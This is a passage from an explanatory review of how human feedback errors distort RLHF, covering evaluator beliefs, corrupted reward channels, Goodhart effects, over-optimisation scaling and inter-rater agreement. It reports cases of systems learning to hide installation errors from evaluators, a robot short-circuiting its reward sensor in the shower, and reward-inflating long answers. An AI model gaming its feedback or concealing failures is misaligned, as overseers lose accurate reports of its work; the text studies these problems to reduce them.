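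The assistant can make a similar mistake. Suppose CUDA has only a one-in-ten chance of installing, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping after the drivers earns 1 point, while trying to install CUDA earns −2.5 on average, so the assistant should stop. But stopping leaves a silent log, so the evaluator values it at only −4.4. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail and to leave the errors visible in the log.

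Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF ranks a policy that isn't truly best above one that is, provided that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. This follows because a policy's credited return equals its true return, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. If the selected policy has a higher credited return than the best one but a lower true return, its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate smaller. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, which trains a system on comparisons without first learning a separate reward.

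Another of their examples shows how the same task can go wrong in different ways. The assistant installs the programming language Python and can then try to add NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time a successful NumPy installation produces no message unless the assistant asks for a detailed log, which the evaluator dislikes. A success without the log is worth 5 points more than stopping after Python, a success with the log is worth 4 more, and a failure is worth 1 less. If half of all attempts succeed, the best plan is to try without the log, which earns an average of 2 points more than stopping.

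Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success. If the assistant stops after Python, she will give it 4.5 points for work it never attempted, so RLHF trains it to stop there. If she is only 10% sure, she gives −0.25 points on average to quiet attempts and 1.5 to attempts with the detailed log, so RLHF trains the assistant to produce logs that she doesn't want to read.

These cases are deliberately simple, but the same kind of failure has appeared in training. Lang and Forré cite an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a simulated overseer did not know whether the system had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the system learned to approach the ghost.

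### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If the trainers know what the evaluator believes when she sees each log, they can look for true returns that would explain her feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they had set.

| Task and chance of success | What the evaluator thinks a silent log means | Best behaviour | Learned by ordinary RLHF | Learned when training accounts for her beliefs |
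|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | Hidden failure, 50% | Try, showing errors | Try, hiding errors | Try, hiding errors |
| CUDA, 10% | Hidden failure, 90% | Stop after the drivers | Try, showing errors | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 90% | Try quietly | Stop after Python | Try quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 10% | Try quietly | Try with the detailed log | Try quietly |

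Accounting for her beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of the four cases. It failed in the first row because the log of a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. Her feedback therefore reveals only the average value of these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

Suppose the evaluator thinks success with error messages off and success with them on are equally likely. If we add 100 points to the first and subtract 100 from the second, all her feedback stays the same. A system that inferred these returns would switch off error messages, even though its model of her beliefs was correct. The same ambiguity exists in the second row, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck.

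The NumPy task has no such ambiguity. Rewards add up across steps, and the other logs give the system enough information about individual steps to work out the value of stopping after Python. If the evaluator scores a silent log 4.5 points above that value, and she is 90% sure that a silent log means success, then a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points.

Lang and colleagues describe exactly what feedback leaves open when the evaluator's beliefs are known. Let Γ be the rule that turns rewards into returns, and B the rule that turns returns into credited returns. Apart from a constant, the inferred returns can differ from the true ones by anything in

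ker B ∩ im Γ

The first part, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever she sees. The second, im Γ, contains the changes that some reward function could produce. Her feedback determines the returns, up to a constant, when zero is the only change that belongs to both.

In that case, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes an error in the inferred returns that is at most proportional to it, but the constant of proportionality depends on what she believes. In the NumPy example, if her belief is 90% and the trainers assume 80%, they will infer that a quiet success is worth about 5.6 points instead of 5. If her belief is 10% and they assume 20%, they will infer 2.5 points, half the true value.

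Finding out what a real evaluator believes would be much harder. Beliefs differ from person to person, and people don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that people don't calculate expected returns the way their model assumes. Because their experiments used simulated evaluators, they don't show whether trainers could learn enough about a real person's beliefs to correct her feedback.

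### Feedback from a better viewpoint

Trainers may not need to model the evaluator's beliefs if they can get feedback from somewhere with a better view. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies when this is enough. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function determines what reward the robot observes there. The observed reward matches the true reward in most states but can be very different in a few.

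If any state could be corrupt in any way, the robot has no way to know what to do, which is the result on corrupted rewards that Armstrong and Mindermann used. The robot can still do badly when the corruption is limited. Suppose it can go to any of ten rooms and stay there, it knows that at most two give false readings, and most of the rooms are reasonably good. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can end up 0.9 points per step below the best room, on a scale from 0 to 1.

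This can happen even if the robot treats its readings only as evidence about the true reward. The robot learns about each room only while it is there, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict a false reading.

The robot can do much better if it gets feedback about one room while standing in another, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. Suppose there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false readings. If the robot is told in both rooms that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, this must be true, because at least one room gives true readings. But if the robot gets a reading only for the room it is in, and sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second, either reading could be false, so both rooms might be worth 0 or both might be worth 1.

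More generally, suppose the robot can reach every state and at most q states are corrupt. It can learn a state's true reward if it gets feedback about that state from one known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, in which case most of the reports must be right. For example, it could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower.

In the case of the stained rug, three cameras would be enough if at most one of them gives a misleading view.

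The result assumes that errors depend on where the feedback comes from, not on what it is about. This is reasonable for a sensor that gives wrong readings only in the shower, where it gets wet. But someone who mistakes a dangerous program for a safe one is likely to make the same mistake wherever she is asked. Everitt and colleagues say that their assumption is natural for faulty sensors and that human misjudgements probably need a different analysis.

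They also propose a method that doesn't depend on the cause of the errors. The robot chooses at random among all the states with high observed rewards, instead of going to the one with the highest. If it can stay wherever it likes, good states are plentiful, and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average shortfall is at most about 0.06 points per step. But the method requires corruption to be rare. If a quarter of the states could be corrupt, the guarantee would only limit the shortfall to 0.75 points per step, which is little protection.

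### Seeing everything and still missing something

Lang and Forré extend the belief model to evaluators who don't understand what they see. They think it unrealistic that people imagine whole histories and assign probabilities to them. In their model, an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether a program works or is easy to read. She cares about each feature to some degree, and her feedback depends on which features she believes are present:

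true return = Σ (strength of a feature) × (how much she cares about it)

feedback = Σ (strength she believes it has) × (how much she cares about it)

In one example, an evaluator reads programs in full. One contains a security vulnerability, but she doesn't notice a vulnerability in any of them, so her feedback would be the same whether she hated vulnerabilities or liked them. A system could infer that she likes them and start writing programs that contain them.

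The feedback becomes informative if we add a program with a vulnerability that she does notice. Suppose she gives 2 points to a valid program that looks safe to her and −6 to an otherwise identical program with a vulnerability she can see. The vulnerability must then be worth −8 points to her. If the first program also contains one that she missed, its true value to her is −6, so the system has learned what she wants partly from her mistaken rating of 2.

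Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the true returns. One way to guarantee this is to show the evaluator enough examples that every set of features that can really occur can be built by adding and subtracting the sets she believes she saw. Her beliefs don't have to be correct, but the system needs accurate information about what they were. In the example, it needs information about which vulnerabilities exist and which ones she noticed, and her ratings alone would not provide either.

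Nobody is likely to have an exact list of an evaluator's features and beliefs, so Lang and Forré ask when a different model of the evaluator could replace the true one. They say one belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the other allows. If a model covers the true one and is also complete, any values in it that fit the evaluator's feedback will give the correct returns, so the trainers don't need to know the true model.

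A model that allows more possibilities is more likely to include the true one, but it may leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator wants the hand to press the button, which it can do only from the same square. She watches from below, so she can see which column the hand is in but not its row. She doesn't care which way round the scene is.

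If the trainers know that only pressing can be rewarded, they could use a model that lists every arrangement of the hand and the button separately but gives the same reward to arrangements that are rotations or mirror images of each other. This model covers the evaluator's way of thinking and is complete, so her feedback determines the returns.

If the trainers allow mirror images to have different rewards, their model still covers the evaluator's but is no longer complete. For example, it allows a bonus of 1 point for pressing when the hand is in the square above the button and a penalty of 1 point when it is in the square below. The evaluator can't tell the two positions apart and thinks them equally likely, so the bonus and the penalty cancel out in her feedback. The trainers therefore need a model broad enough to include her beliefs and some outside knowledge to narrow down her values.

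Lang and Forré propose building covering models in practice from foundation models, large AI systems trained on broad collections of data. Such a system would supply both the features and an estimate of what the evaluator believes about them. Its concepts could differ from hers, as long as a linear formula could translate its features into hers and also get her beliefs right. Lang and Forré take some encouragement from research that uses a similar kind of translation to find human-interpretable features inside language models.

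Their paper is theoretical, and they present this as a preliminary proposal for others to test. It remains open whether a foundation model could predict which mistakes a particular evaluator will make. The theory also assumes that the evaluator's values are a weighted sum of features. This would be wrong if, for instance, she minded a vulnerability only in programs that handle money and the model had no separate feature for vulnerabilities in those programs.

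### Evaluators who know different things

A security specialist might catch a vulnerability in a program but be a poor judge of whether the program is easy to use. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) argue that the reliability of feedback depends on who gives it and how much that person knows about the relevant part of the task. The leading RLHF methods of the time treated all feedback as if it came from one source. Daniels-Koch and Freedman extended an existing RLHF benchmark to include evaluators with different expertise, tested a leading method on it, and explored better ways to choose what to ask and whom.

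The Bradley–Terry formula shows why this could help. Suppose a pharmacist and two people without medical training compare two answers about a drug. One answer is better by 1 point, and nobody knows in advance which. The pharmacist has a rationality coefficient of 2 on such questions, so she picks the better answer about 88% of the time. The others each have a coefficient of 0.2, so they each pick it about 55% of the time.

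If the pharmacist prefers the second answer and the other two prefer the first, a majority vote would choose the first. But if their errors are independent, the formula gives odds of about five to one in favour of the second. If the question were which answer is friendlier, the pharmacist's opinion might deserve no extra weight.

To use such weights, trainers have to know who is reliable about what. Published work often lacks even simpler information. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review that found that the methodology sections of most major RLHF papers give no statistics on agreement between evaluators.

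Even those figures would not reveal every kind of ignorance, because people can be consistently wrong. Someone who has never heard of a certain vulnerability may choose a short program that contains it over a longer, safe one every time, and so may everyone else with the same training. A method that judges expertise by consistency would give their answers a high weight.

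## Does it matter in which direction feedback is wrong?

Two sets of feedback can contain equally large mistakes and still train very different systems. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on human evaluators' ratings of its answers. The reference gives an answer 1 point for each unit of accuracy and 0.2 for each unit of polish. Polish is easier to notice, so the evaluators give 0.6 points for accuracy and 0.8 for polish. They still want more of both, and whether their mistake does harm depends on which changes the chatbot can make.

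### Which changes does feedback get right?

We can draw each set of weights as an arrow on a graph, with accuracy along the bottom and polish up the side. Each arrow points in the direction in which its score rises fastest. The angle θ between them comes from a standard formula:

cos θ = (1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (√(1² + 0.2²) × √(0.6² + 0.8²)) ≈ 0.745

This makes θ about 42 degrees. Feedback is right about a proposed change if it gives the change the same sign as the reference does, even if it gets the size wrong.

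| Change to an answer | Reference | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 more accuracy, 0.5 less polish | +0.9 | +0.2 | They agree |
| 0.5 less accuracy, 1 more polish | −0.3 | +0.5 | Feedback misleads |

Feedback would be wrong about changes that lie in two opposite wedges of the graph, each 42 degrees wide. Together the wedges fill 84 of the 360 degrees, or 23% of changes in random directions. This share is always the angle divided by 180 degrees, however many features the answers have. At 180 degrees, feedback would be wrong about every change, as when an evaluator answers backwards.

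The weights in this illustration are invented, and a system in training doesn't try changes at random. If nothing limits the chatbot, it can move straight in the feedback's direction. Each step of length 1 adds 0.6 units of accuracy and 0.8 of polish, which is worth 0.76 points by the reference. Any feedback less than 90 degrees off would then lead to better answers.

### How limits turn gains into losses

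Now suppose the chatbot can put 10 units of effort into each answer, and each unit adds one unit of accuracy or one of polish. At first it adds both, in the proportions that raise the feedback's score fastest. Once it has used all 10 units, it can raise that score further only by moving effort from accuracy to polish. Each unit it moves raises the feedback's score by 0.2 points and lowers the reference's score by 0.8.

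| Stage | Accuracy | Polish | Score by the feedback | Score by the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effort runs out | 4.3 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| End of training | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| What the reference ranks highest | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

The chatbot gets better and then worse while its feedback score keeps rising, as Goodhart's law predicts. This happens because the limit rules out changes that would raise both the chatbot's quality and its feedback score, leaving only changes that would raise one and lower the other.

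In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) show that the same geometry applies to any policy in an environment with a finite number of states and actions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward, so every reward function is a direction in the space of frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces, because a robot that spends more time in the kitchen has to spend less elsewhere.

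Suppose training starts inside this solid and moves in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest. If the angle between the learned reward and the reference reward is below 90 degrees, the reference reward also rises at first. When the route reaches a face of the solid, it turns and continues along that face. Each turn can lead in a direction that lowers the reference reward.

A smaller angle between the two rewards makes a loss less likely. Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle so that it is zero when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, as with Skalse and Abate's distance. But even a reward that is wrong about only one state can do great harm if limits keep the system from reaching the best outcomes, as in the three-state example.

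To see how often such losses occur, the researchers simulated small worlds of up to 512 states, such as grids, trees and random networks. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to produce learned rewards at various angles from the true one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they increased the optimisation pressure. That figure depends on how they chose the rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems.

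### When to stop

Training usually starts with the changes that raise the learned reward most per unit of distance. Later changes raise it less and less, and these are the ones that may lower the reference's score. In the chatbot example, a change can raise the feedback's score and lower the reference's only if it adds less than sin 42°, or 0.67 points, to the feedback's score per unit of distance.

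Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop. Let θ be the largest angle that the trainers think possible. They should stop as soon as, for the next step,

gain in learned return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the learned reward's arrow

The chatbot gains 1 point per unit of distance until its effort runs out. After that, moving a unit of effort from accuracy to polish gains 0.2 points over a distance of 1.41, or 0.14 points per unit of distance. This is below 0.67, so training stops when the effort runs out, and the chatbot keeps its 5.4 points instead of falling to 2.

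If the true angle is no larger than θ, the rule guarantees that the system never gets worse as measured by the reference. If the gains per unit of distance also keep shrinking, no other stopping point on the same route has a better worst case. In the researchers' experiments, the rule prevented every decline in the reference measure.

The rule also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The losses tended to be smaller when θ was small. The rule loses reward because it stops training early enough to protect every reference within the angle, and most of them may not need protecting. For example, some customers might give accuracy 0.2 points and polish 1. Their weights are only 26 degrees from the feedback's, so the rule stops training at the same place for them, with a score of 6.6. Their score would have risen to 10 if training had continued.

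To use the rule, trainers need a reliable upper limit on the angle, which they might estimate by having experts judge some of the behaviour. If the limit is too low, the rule can fail completely. Calculating how far a policy has moved also takes a lot of computation in a large environment.

### Approving bad options and rejecting good ones

A score can also be too high or too low. A system that searches for high scores is much more likely to find options whose scores are too high than ones whose scores are too low. Suppose 1 option in 100 is bad but rated higher than all the rest. A system that picks an option at random will pick one of these 1% of the time. If it draws 100 options at random and takes the highest rated, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 draws, it is over 99.99%.

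Rating a good option too low is much less serious than rating a bad one too high. If 1 option in 100 is excellent but gets the lowest rating, the system misses it and takes another good option.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove a version of this for a checker that either approves or rejects each answer. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, and α the share of wrong answers that the checker approves. If it approves every correct answer, then however many answers the system generates, the chance that it ends up with a correct one cannot exceed

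p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If the checker instead rejects some correct answers but never approves a wrong one, the chance approaches 100%. The table compares two such checkers when 10% of answers are correct. The system picks at random from the approved answers, or from all the answers if the checker approves none.

| Answers generated | Chance of a correct pick if the checker approves 10% of wrong answers | Chance of a correct pick if the checker rejects 50% of correct answers |
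|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 46% | 43% |
| 100 | 53% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | Almost 100% |

The two checkers are about equally useful with ten answers, but with a hundred, the one that never approves a wrong answer is far better, even though it rejects half of the correct ones.

Wrongful rejections stop being harmless when the checker also makes wrongful approvals. A checker that made both kinds of mistake at the rates in the table would approve 5 correct answers for every 9 wrong ones, and the highest possible chance of a correct pick would fall from 53% to 36%.

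Agrawal and colleagues study AI systems that check reasoning one step at a time. Developers often train these checkers on people's labels for each step. In one large dataset, 73% of the labelled steps are correct but only 14% of the full solutions are, because a wrong solution can contain many correct steps. The researchers argue that this imbalance makes checkers too likely to approve a step. One checker approved 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones.

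AI judges that assess whole answers often err toward approval. In 14 of 20 test conditions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judges' mistakes were wrongful approvals. Human judges may err differently.

The harm from wrongful approvals depends on more than their number. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes language models trained with a checker that accepted numbers close to the right answer. One version accepted numbers on either side of the right answer, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it went worse. The paper suggests that this checker consistently pushed the models' guesses in one direction, either too high or too low.

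### How far can a system search before it gets worse?

The rise and fall in the chatbot example also occurs in real language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and called it over-optimisation. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly, either by taking the best of n answers or by using reinforcement learning.

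They measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence, which is zero for an unchanged system and grows as its answers become less typical of the original one. For the best of n answers it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the change in the gold score closely followed these formulas:

best of n: d(α − βd)

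reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast the score rises at first, and β determines how strongly the search then lowers it. (This α is not the checker's error rate.) With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. The researchers chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

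Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models performed hardly better than chance. Penalising the system for its divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues think the true score fell mainly because the search reached answers unlike those in the training data. Independent, normally distributed noise would not explain the fall. If the learned reward were the true score plus such noise, the system would waste part of its search on options whose learned reward was too high by chance, but the true score would still rise on average.

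Every label was correct by the gold model's standard, so mistakes by human evaluators would add further error. The problem also occurs in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the standard.

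How far a system can usefully search depends on how much feedback it has. In a mathematical model by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the true scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A system has M comparisons between answers and may diverge from the original by at most K. However it uses the comparisons, its average gain cannot exceed

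σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. Once K reaches roughly log(pM), searching harder no longer helps, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to guide the search. More feedback raises the limit only slowly. If every answer suits every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gold score their reward models could reach grew with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts. For the smallest reward models, growth with log M fitted almost as well. The pattern remained when the researchers randomly changed a third of the labels. In all their experiments, they only selected or reweighted existing answers, and they left tests with human preferences and full training to future work.

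### Rare but enormous errors

Statisticians say height has a light tail, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Wealth has a heavy tail, because a few people are many thousands of times richer than average. Two people with a combined height of 4.2 metres are probably both tall, but if two people have a combined wealth of £10 billion, nearly all of it probably belongs to one of them.

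A learned reward is the sum of the true score and an error. If the errors have a light tail, an option with a very high learned reward probably has both a good true score and a favourable error. But if the errors have a much heavier tail than the true scores, the option's high reward probably comes from a very large error, and its true score may be no better than average.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective one can be before the score stops being a useful guide. If the errors are independent of the reference but heavy-tailed, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the score and the reference. If the errors are normally distributed, the score still tracks the reference among the selected options down to a fraction of roughly exp(−1/(2(1/ρ²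 − 1))).

| Correlation with the reference | Smallest useful fraction, heavy-tailed errors | Smallest useful fraction, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 14% | About 1 in 50 billion |
| 0.99995 | 1% | No practical limit |

When errors in feedback are heavy-tailed, even a 0.99 correlation between feedback and what people value might not justify choosing the highest-rated of ten options, though that correlation would look excellent in any test of feedback.

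Errors may also depend on how good the option is. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow for this in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed and the errors vary less, the true score keeps rising as the search continues, whether or not the errors are related to the true scores. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors occur where the true score is lowest. Raising the learned reward then drives the true score down to its minimum. Feedback might have this pattern if, for example, the most worthless answers were also the ones that could fool evaluators most.

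Developers often try to limit over-optimisation by penalising KL divergence from the original system, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors in the reward model can make this penalty fail. Suppose the original system gives a certain useless answer once in a trillion replies, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at a million points. A system that gives this answer once in 100,000 replies, and otherwise behaves as before, gains an average of 10 points. Its divergence is only about 0.00015, compared with 0.19 for taking the better of two answers. The penalty would therefore be tiny, and users would get no better answers.

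Kwa and colleagues prove that the true score of the best policy rises without limit as the penalty gets weaker, if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true score and the true score has no upper limit.

The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also used an algorithm to search for text that one of the models scores unusually highly. Using that text in 1% of replies would raise the average score by only a few hundredths of a point, and the text was so improbable that this would produce a divergence of about 13. This is encouraging, but light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of the true score. A reward with a fixed maximum would rule out the heavy-tailed case.

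### Feedback is evidence about the situations it came from

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's reward function as evidence about what she wants, rather than as the definition of it. The evidence concerns the situations she had in mind when she wrote the function. The method assumes that designers tend to choose a reward function if it leads to behaviour they want in the training environment, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains.

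Suppose the owner of the household robot wrote its reward function for a house where nobody leaves laptops on the floor. In a new house, a laptop lies on the direct route, and going round it takes two extra steps, each of which loses the robot 1 point. Her reward function doesn't mention laptops, so a robot that takes it literally will drive over the laptop to save 2 points.

A robot that uses inverse reward design instead considers which true rewards could have led her to write this function. A penalty of 0 for crushing a laptop would fit, and so would a penalty of 1,000, because the penalty makes no difference in a house without laptops. So the robot has no evidence about laptops, and if it plans cautiously, it will go round them. It does have evidence about stains, since her rewards made it go round the rug.

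Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that cautious planning of this kind can help reduce harmful side effects. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines evidence from different situations by having designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments and treating each function as an observation of what they want.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons and ratings, but it has drawbacks. The cautious robot would also go round an old newspaper. It has to recognise that the laptop is something new, and it may fail to if it mistakes the laptop for a floor tile. And if the robot left a stain in the first house that the owner never saw, her reward function may not have produced the behaviour she wanted even there.

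A system can enter unfamiliar situations because the world changes, as when its owner moves house. It can also create them by searching for high rewards. Suppose evaluators compared answers of between 50 and 300 words and usually preferred the longer one, and the reward model learned to give 1 point per 100 words. That rule may be roughly right for answers of that length. But a system that maximises the learned reward might write 3,000 words, and it would earn 27 of its 30 points for length beyond anything the evaluators had judged. Gao and colleagues mention seeing systems write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

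Trainers who measure the angle between feedback and the reference only on familiar answers can therefore be misled. The angle may be small for answers of up to 300 words and large for answers of 3,000.

The problem could get worse as systems become more capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently advanced system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes in a complex environment will tend to cause a catastrophe. They prove this under conditions in which simple or even random behaviour would be safe, so the danger comes from the system's competence. Limiting its capabilities by the right amount would avoid the catastrophe and still produce valuable results. The argument applies to fixed objectives, and a system that kept correcting its objective with new feedback might behave differently.

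### Which errors are harmless?

Errors about poor options often do no harm, because a system that searches for good options rejects the poor ones anyway. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares learned rewards that reverse the order of the best answers with others that reverse the order of the worst. When the best answers were in the wrong order, performance could look acceptable under light optimisation pressure but collapsed as the pressure grew. The paper concludes that a reward model can guide training well even if it ranks only the high-quality answers accurately.

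Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out what other errors do under policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. In a simplified setting with one prompt and unrelated answers, the system's tendency to give an answer changes at a rate of

(probability of the answer) × (its learned reward − the current average reward)

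A wrong score below the average only makes the answer rarer, which does no harm unless that answer was the best one. A wrong score for a very improbable answer also has little effect, because the effect is multiplied by the answer's probability.

That protection lasts only for a limited amount of training, and it depends on the method. Taking the best of a million draws will probably find a one-in-a-million answer with an inflated score, while a short run of policy gradient training will hardly change how often such an answer occurs.

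Some feedback errors help the system learn. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 point, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the system initially gives the mediocre answer much more often than the best. If the rewards are correct, the system first learns to give the mediocre answer almost every time, and the best answer becomes so rare that the system may take an extremely long time to find it again. If the evaluators wrongly give the mediocre answer −1, the system learns to give the best answer without first settling on the mediocre one.

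Partial credit from evaluators can help a system learn, as described earlier, but it can also lead the system to learn only part of a task. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. In those cases, rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, either method tended to work. In some other cases, partial credit succeeded where the stricter reward failed, so the difficulty of the instructions at the start of training is not the only factor.

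Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks answers correctly, counting every wrong ranking equally. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models to see how well this accuracy predicted the results, using another reward model as the standard. They also tested a version of the measure that does not penalize wrong rankings when the worse answers still score below the average. It usually predicted better than plain accuracy which reward model would train the best system, but its correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

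## How consistent and accurate is human feedback when it is measured?

The easiest way to test feedback is to give two people the same task and count how often their answers match. The count means little unless we know how often they would match by chance. *PairPref* (2026), a test of when AI assistants should use what they know about a user's preferences, contains an extreme example. Two evaluators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs. But someone who accepted every pair without reading any of them would have agreed with the stricter evaluator just as often.

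Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here the observed and chance agreement are both 99.5%, so kappa is 0. The evaluators may have been right about every pair, but their agreement is no evidence that they would reject the same bad pairs.

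### How often do two people agree?

How much people agree with each other depends heavily on the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI-generated responses, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). People usually agree much less when they choose between two answers.

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 pairs of shorter answers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, each judged by two screened experts and two ordinary crowdworkers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people judge pairs from Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset,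 and compared their choices with the dataset's existing labels.

| Study | Whose answers | Agreement | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | Two evaluators | Almost 80% | About 50% if ties are rare |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Two experts | 71.4% | 50% |
| Wu | A participant and the dataset's label | 56.1% | 50% |
| Jha | Two experts, with ties as a third answer | 49.9% | 33% or more |

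Early figures were in the same range. Wu reports that the researchers who built Anthropic-HH in 2022 agreed with their evaluators 63% of the time.

The experts who compared research reports agreed with an overall kappa of 0.43. Agreement was highest for law (0.50) and science (0.48), where they could check more of the claims, and lowest for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). Agreement also depends on the form of the question. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging aesthetic quality agreed more closely when they compared two items than when they scored each one out of five. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. One gave the lowest or highest possible score 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time.

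Agreement sets an upper limit on accuracy. If every pair of reports has one right answer, then whenever two experts disagree, one of them is wrong. The experts disagreed on 28.6% of pairs, so on average they were wrong at least 14.3% of the time. By the same reasoning, the MultiPref experts were right at most 75% of the time. Accuracy could be much lower than these limits, because people can agree and still be wrong, as the hidden stain on the rug showed. The limits don't apply if the best report depends on the reader.

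The paper on research reports treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any AI system that predicts the experts' choices, but a system could exceed it. If, in each pair, 83% of experts prefer the same report, two experts chosen at random will agree about 72% of the time, while a system that always picks the more popular report will agree with a random expert 83% of the time.

### Do people agree with themselves?

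Two people may disagree because they have different tastes, but one person's tastes shouldn't change much in three days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like answers that draw on personal information from their earlier chats. Participants compared answers to their own questions, so they judged only what they themselves wanted. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

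Participants preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 pairs, or 68%. When they had first called an answer much better, they preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it slightly better. Random choices would match at most half the time, since participants could also call the two answers about the same.

A person who picks one answer 80% of the time would give the same answer twice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If the participants had settled leanings like this, about one answer in five went against their own leaning. But with only ten participants, the true retest rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

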